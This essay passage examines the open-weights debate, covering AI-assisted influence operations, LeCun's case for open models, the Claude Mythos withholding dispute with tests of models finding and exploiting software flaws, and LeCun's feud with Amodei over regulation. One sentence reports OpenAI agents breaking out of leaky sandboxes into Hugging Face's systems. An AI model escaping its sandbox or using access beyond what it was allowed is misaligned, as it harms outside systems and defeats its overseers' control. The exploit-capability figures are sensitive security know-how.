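AI also seems to have expanded the business of running influence campaigns for hire. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios that cheaper production had allowed many more companies to enter it (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). NBC News reported that the analytics company Graphika had examined nine ongoing operations, including some it tied to China and Russia, and found that all nine had increasingly adopted AI for text, images, video or translation, frequently with poor results (*Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'*, 2025).

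The evidence on reach favours Rao. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) suggests that some posts in one campaign attracted attention more because popular accounts posted them than because AI was used. In a dating scam, paid advertisements seem to have brought in the victims.

It is harder to separate writing from reach in two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. One was Russian and ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI placed it in Category 5 on its impact scale, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to forge leaked documents. Much of what the centre published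 seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. The fake writers reached the readers of real publications this way. If a model helps an impostor convince an editor, better writing does increase reach somewhat, which Rao's argument left out.

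OpenAI's reports cover only the accounts it caught using its own services. A propagandist who runs an open model privately never appears in OpenAI's logs, so investigators have to find the campaign from its posts.

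## LeCun's case for open models since 2019

LeCun still thinks that possible misuse is a poor reason to withhold a general-purpose model. Since 2023 he has added three arguments that were not in his joke about babies: that a few companies will control what people read, that most countries will depend on foreign AI, and that some labs exaggerate dangers so that governments will outlaw their competitors. In November 2026 he applied the last argument to GPT-2.

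### Galactica, LLaMA and Voicebox

In November 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, put a demo of Galactica online. Galactica was a language model trained on scientific papers, and users soon got it to write confident nonsense in the style of an encyclopedia, including a history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days. LeCun complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it", and asked, "Happy?"

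He was again treating misuse as the user's fault. But many of Galactica's critics were worried about people using it as Meta intended, such as a student who asks for a summary of the research and gets invented references. The baby joke doesn't address that complaint about a faulty product. Meta took down only the public website and left the weights available to researchers.

Meta was more careful with its next models. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, partly to prevent misuse. The weights leaked within about a week. In June it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording, and withheld the model and the code because of the risk of misuse, much the same reason OpenAI had given for withholding GPT-2.

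LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist but did not run the company, and he may have opposed either restriction, so neither makes him a hypocrite. He argued for openness when Meta's leaders debated what to do with Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his account that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, pressed for release in weekly arguments until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. Meta published the weights in July 2023 and allowed most companies to use them commercially. Still, Voicebox shows that a company can withhold a model for fear of misuse without wanting to ban open models, which is relevant to the motives LeCun later attributed to Amodei.

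By then LeCun was accusing other labs of wanting such a ban. That autumn he warned of "regulatory capture", in which companies keep competitors out by shaping the rules meant to restrain them. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed the "superiority complex" of companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely. In October 2023 he named the people he was accusing on X, formerly Twitter. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

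While still at Meta, LeCun told Fast Company Middle East that people would one day reach everything online through a virtual assistant, which should be open source because so much would depend on it. In December 2024 he argued for open-source AI at the UN Security Council. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong open model in early 2025, he said it showed that open source was catching up with closed models, and that people were wrong to see it as China catching up with America.

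LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which learn from images, sound and sensor data to predict an action's results. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that the company raised €1 billion and that it, too, is open source.

### The Mythos dispute

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding software flaws, and declined to release it to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organisations, so that they could repair important software first. Two days later LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". According to NewsX (2026), he was replying to a post by AISLE, a security company, and suggested that smaller, cheaper models could probably do much the same.

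Anthropic had far better evidence of danger from Mythos than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019, though many people compared the two. OpenAI had some convincing text samples and a theory of how propagandists might use them, while Anthropic had thousands of serious software flaws that Mythos had found, some of which outsiders could check. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times.

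After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. In one of Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, its previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic most, because Mythos could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

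AISLE tested the first step. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised, explained some of its context, and asked small models whether it was safe. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model explained it fully.

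A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the flaw had gone. Fort gave six of the models both versions, three times each, and published the results:

| Model | Flagged the faulty FreeBSD code | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Explained the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | fully |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | no |
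| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | no |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | no |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | no |

Three of the six models gave the same verdict on the faulty and the repaired code every time, so their success on the faulty version is very weak evidence that they can detect faults. GPT-OSS-120b did much better, and since its weights are public, its result is evidence for LeCun's view.

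Fort acknowledged that he had not asked the models to search a whole program and that none of them had built a working exploit. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, by a professional penetration tester, adds that the OpenBSD prompt hinted at the answer by telling models to consider the arithmetic that caused the flaw. Semgrep, another security company, gave publicly available models the right files and tools but only a general instruction to find vulnerabilities. None of them found either flaw, and most runs failed even when Semgrep pointed out the function to examine.

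AISLE sells a system that finds flaws by combining models with other software, so it had a commercial reason to play down Mythos, but it also had relevant experience. Fort replied beneath another copy of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that critics were confusing his small experiments with AISLE's real system, which he said had matched and sometimes beaten Mythos at finding new flaws in heavily checked software. If he is right, a good system built around weaker models can do some of what Mythos does. This claim is narrower than LeCun's because such a system needs AISLE's expertise as well as a cheap model.

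Other results were mixed but mostly favoured Anthropic. A Mythos scan of cURL, a widely used file-transfer program, found one minor flaw, and cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the affair a marketing stunt. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, Mythos achieved full control on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Cisco and CrowdStrike also disagreed with LeCun, saying that such tools cut months of work to minutes, though both were Anthropic partners.

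The British government had less of a stake in the answer. Its AI Security Institute called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks without human help. Anthropic's alarm may have been somewhat overdone, but "self-delusion" is a poor description of it.

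LeCun's reply also has a logical problem. If small open models could do everything Mythos did, withholding Mythos would be pointless, as Lipton had thought withholding GPT-2 was, but attackers everywhere would already have a tool for breaking into important software. Even taken at their strongest, AISLE's findings support the claim that Anthropic's remedy was useless, but not that the danger was imaginary.

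The Mythos delay also had a clearer purpose than the GPT-2 delay in 2019. Software makers who learn of a flaw can fix it, and an attacker who gets Mythos later can't exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. In 2019 Howard wanted AI researchers to copy this practice from computer security. But nobody had a similar fix for the public's willingness to believe a plausible article, so OpenAI spent most of its nine months studying the problem.

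Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. This could suggest that the original alarm was excessive, or that Anthropic had used the time well to improve its safeguards. Fable 5 refuses to help with hacking or sensitive biology, and according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic still believed that without such limits people could use the model to cause serious damage. OpenAI ended its experiment by releasing GPT-2's weights, but Anthropic kept Fable 5's and can still change the model or cut off a user, which is the kind of control LeCun objects to.

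### The printing press

In March 2023 LeCun mocked a proposed six-month pause in AI development by imagining the Catholic Church of 1440 demanding one for the printing press. He returned to the comparison in June 2026. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, he likened limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism", meaning an effort to keep people ignorant (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, and that printing nonetheless brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment.

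The printing press is a better comparison than babies. Like GPT-2 and unlike a human liar, it produces text cheaply and in bulk, which is what OpenAI feared. People did use it to spread falsehoods, but few would now say that rulers should have suppressed it.

The printing press comparison fits Mythos less well. LeCun told the VivaTech audience that language models spread knowledge and don't generate it. But in the UN speech he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models could invent new things "a little bit" because a computer can check the results. Mythos alarmed people because of its coding ability, which could be used to search many systems for weaknesses, something a printing press can't do.

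Most of the UN speech was about who would control AI. LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, some built into glasses. He said no assistant can be unbiased, so languages, cultures, political opinions and democracy will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies make them all. He wants many assistants for the same reason people want many newspapers. Since most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone, he thinks they need an open one they can adapt.

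He and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, set up Project Tapestry to build it. Each partner trains a copy of the model on its own computers, using data that it keeps to itself, such as a national library's digitised books. It then sends the others the changed parameters, and the project combines everyone's changes into one shared model. The partners repeat this as often as possible. At the end, anybody can train the shared model further for a particular language or purpose.

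LeCun said that Tapestry could surpass the closed models, and that groups from countries including India, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam had joined a first workshop in May. He admitted that getting everyone to work together would be difficult. When the journalist Steven Levy asked him at VivaTech when it would happen, he answered, "It's happening now," and pointed to models from Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. These separate national models show that many countries have the skill to take part, but they don't yet show that the joint method works.

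These arguments are more substantial than the joke. They are reasons to want good open models, and therefore reasons against a general ban, but they have little bearing on whether one lab should hold back one model for two months. Anthropic did not harm Kazakhstan's culture by giving Apple and Microsoft time to repair their software, provided that other groups can keep publishing models.

LeCun told the UN that open platforms would win because they are cheaper and easier to run privately. He expects them to displace closed AI, just as Linux, a free operating system, displaced the expensive systems that websites ran on in the 1990s. If he is right, a lab can't stop open platforms by keeping its own model secret, but a government could stop them by law. This helps explain why his criticism has moved from labs that withhold models to labs he accuses of seeking such laws.

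### The charge against Amodei

At VivaTech, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". On 22 November he directed the charge at Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes his post on X: "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers". LeCun said that Amodei wanted open models outlawed so that he would stay in control, and that Amodei had left OpenAI because he was not going to have control there.

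LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei in the US Congress. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, dates the video to a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. Amodei had said that a company running its own model can watch how people use it and cut off abusers, but that once it publishes the weights, the matter is "entirely out of your hands". He was explaining a risk in the clip, and his description of how weights work is accurate.

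Amodei had a part in the GPT-2 decision. He was one of OpenAI's research leaders at the time and is a named author of both the technical paper and the announcement. It is unclear how much of the decision was his, since Clark, Brundage and Askell did much of the public explaining.

But little from 2019 supports LeCun's account of the motive. OpenAI restricted only its own model. In its announcement, it came closest to asking for regulation when it suggested that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI. OpenAI published the full weights that November, while Amodei still worked there, which would be odd if it were trying to outlaw open models. LeCun's 2019 tweet does not mention Amodei, control or a ban. Others suspected OpenAI's motives that week, but Lipton and Chollet thought it wanted publicity, and Anandkumar thought it was making research more closed.

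LeCun's descriptions of Amodei are also hard to reconcile. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that seven weeks before the November post, LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and called warnings that AI could kill everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings. LeCun may mean that Amodei sincerely believes them and also profits from them, but then the warnings aren't simply a means of staying in control.

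The charge is stronger against Anthropic's present position. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no open ones. In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban Chinese open models led the chip maker Nvidia to organise a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading lab to decline to sign. Days earlier, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had warned in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that rules on open models could entrench the largest companies.

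Amodei replied to such criticism on 27 July, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He asked for measures to keep advanced chips from China, stop the large-scale copying of American models by training on their output, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities, would be exempt. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone might soon be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

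Masnick (2026) answered in *open weights* that Anthropic merely wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. The safety test shows how that could happen. Two labs might submit equally capable models, either of which could help a novice attack a power station. The first lab keeps its weights, adds a filter that blocks such requests, watches for people who get round it, and passes. The second wants to publish its weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the filter, so an honest tester has to judge the model without it, and the model fails. The rule is the same for both labs, but at that level of ability only the closed model reaches the public.

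LeCun is wrong that Amodei has openly sought to outlaw open models as such, but the policy could in practice forbid the most capable ones. Fable 5 may be an example, given what Anthropic thinks people could do with it without safeguards. Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and that researchers may find ways to make them safer. According to Faisal, Amodei had not publicly replied to the November post by 25 November.

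### What LeCun would withhold

LeCun seems never to have said which capabilities should lead a developer to withhold a model's weights. In the UN speech he called the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons "very widely overstated" and proposed no threshold. He came closest at VivaTech, while condemning the US government for blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He didn't explain what should happen when the two conflict.

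His usual answer to a specific danger is better engineering. At VivaTech he pointed out that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had dealt with them. When Forlini asked about OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, he blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests programs. That criticism of OpenAI is reasonable, but a better sandbox needs a competent operator to build it, and publishing a model's weights makes the model available to every operator, including those who don't want a sandbox.

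Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises an earlier talk in which LeCun also compared AI with aviation. He said that future systems would have built-in guardrails, and that careful engineering and regulation would make them safe, as they had made aeroplanes safe. Aviation regulators, however, inspect a new airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground it. Similar regulation of AI would be much like the compulsory testing that Amodei wants.
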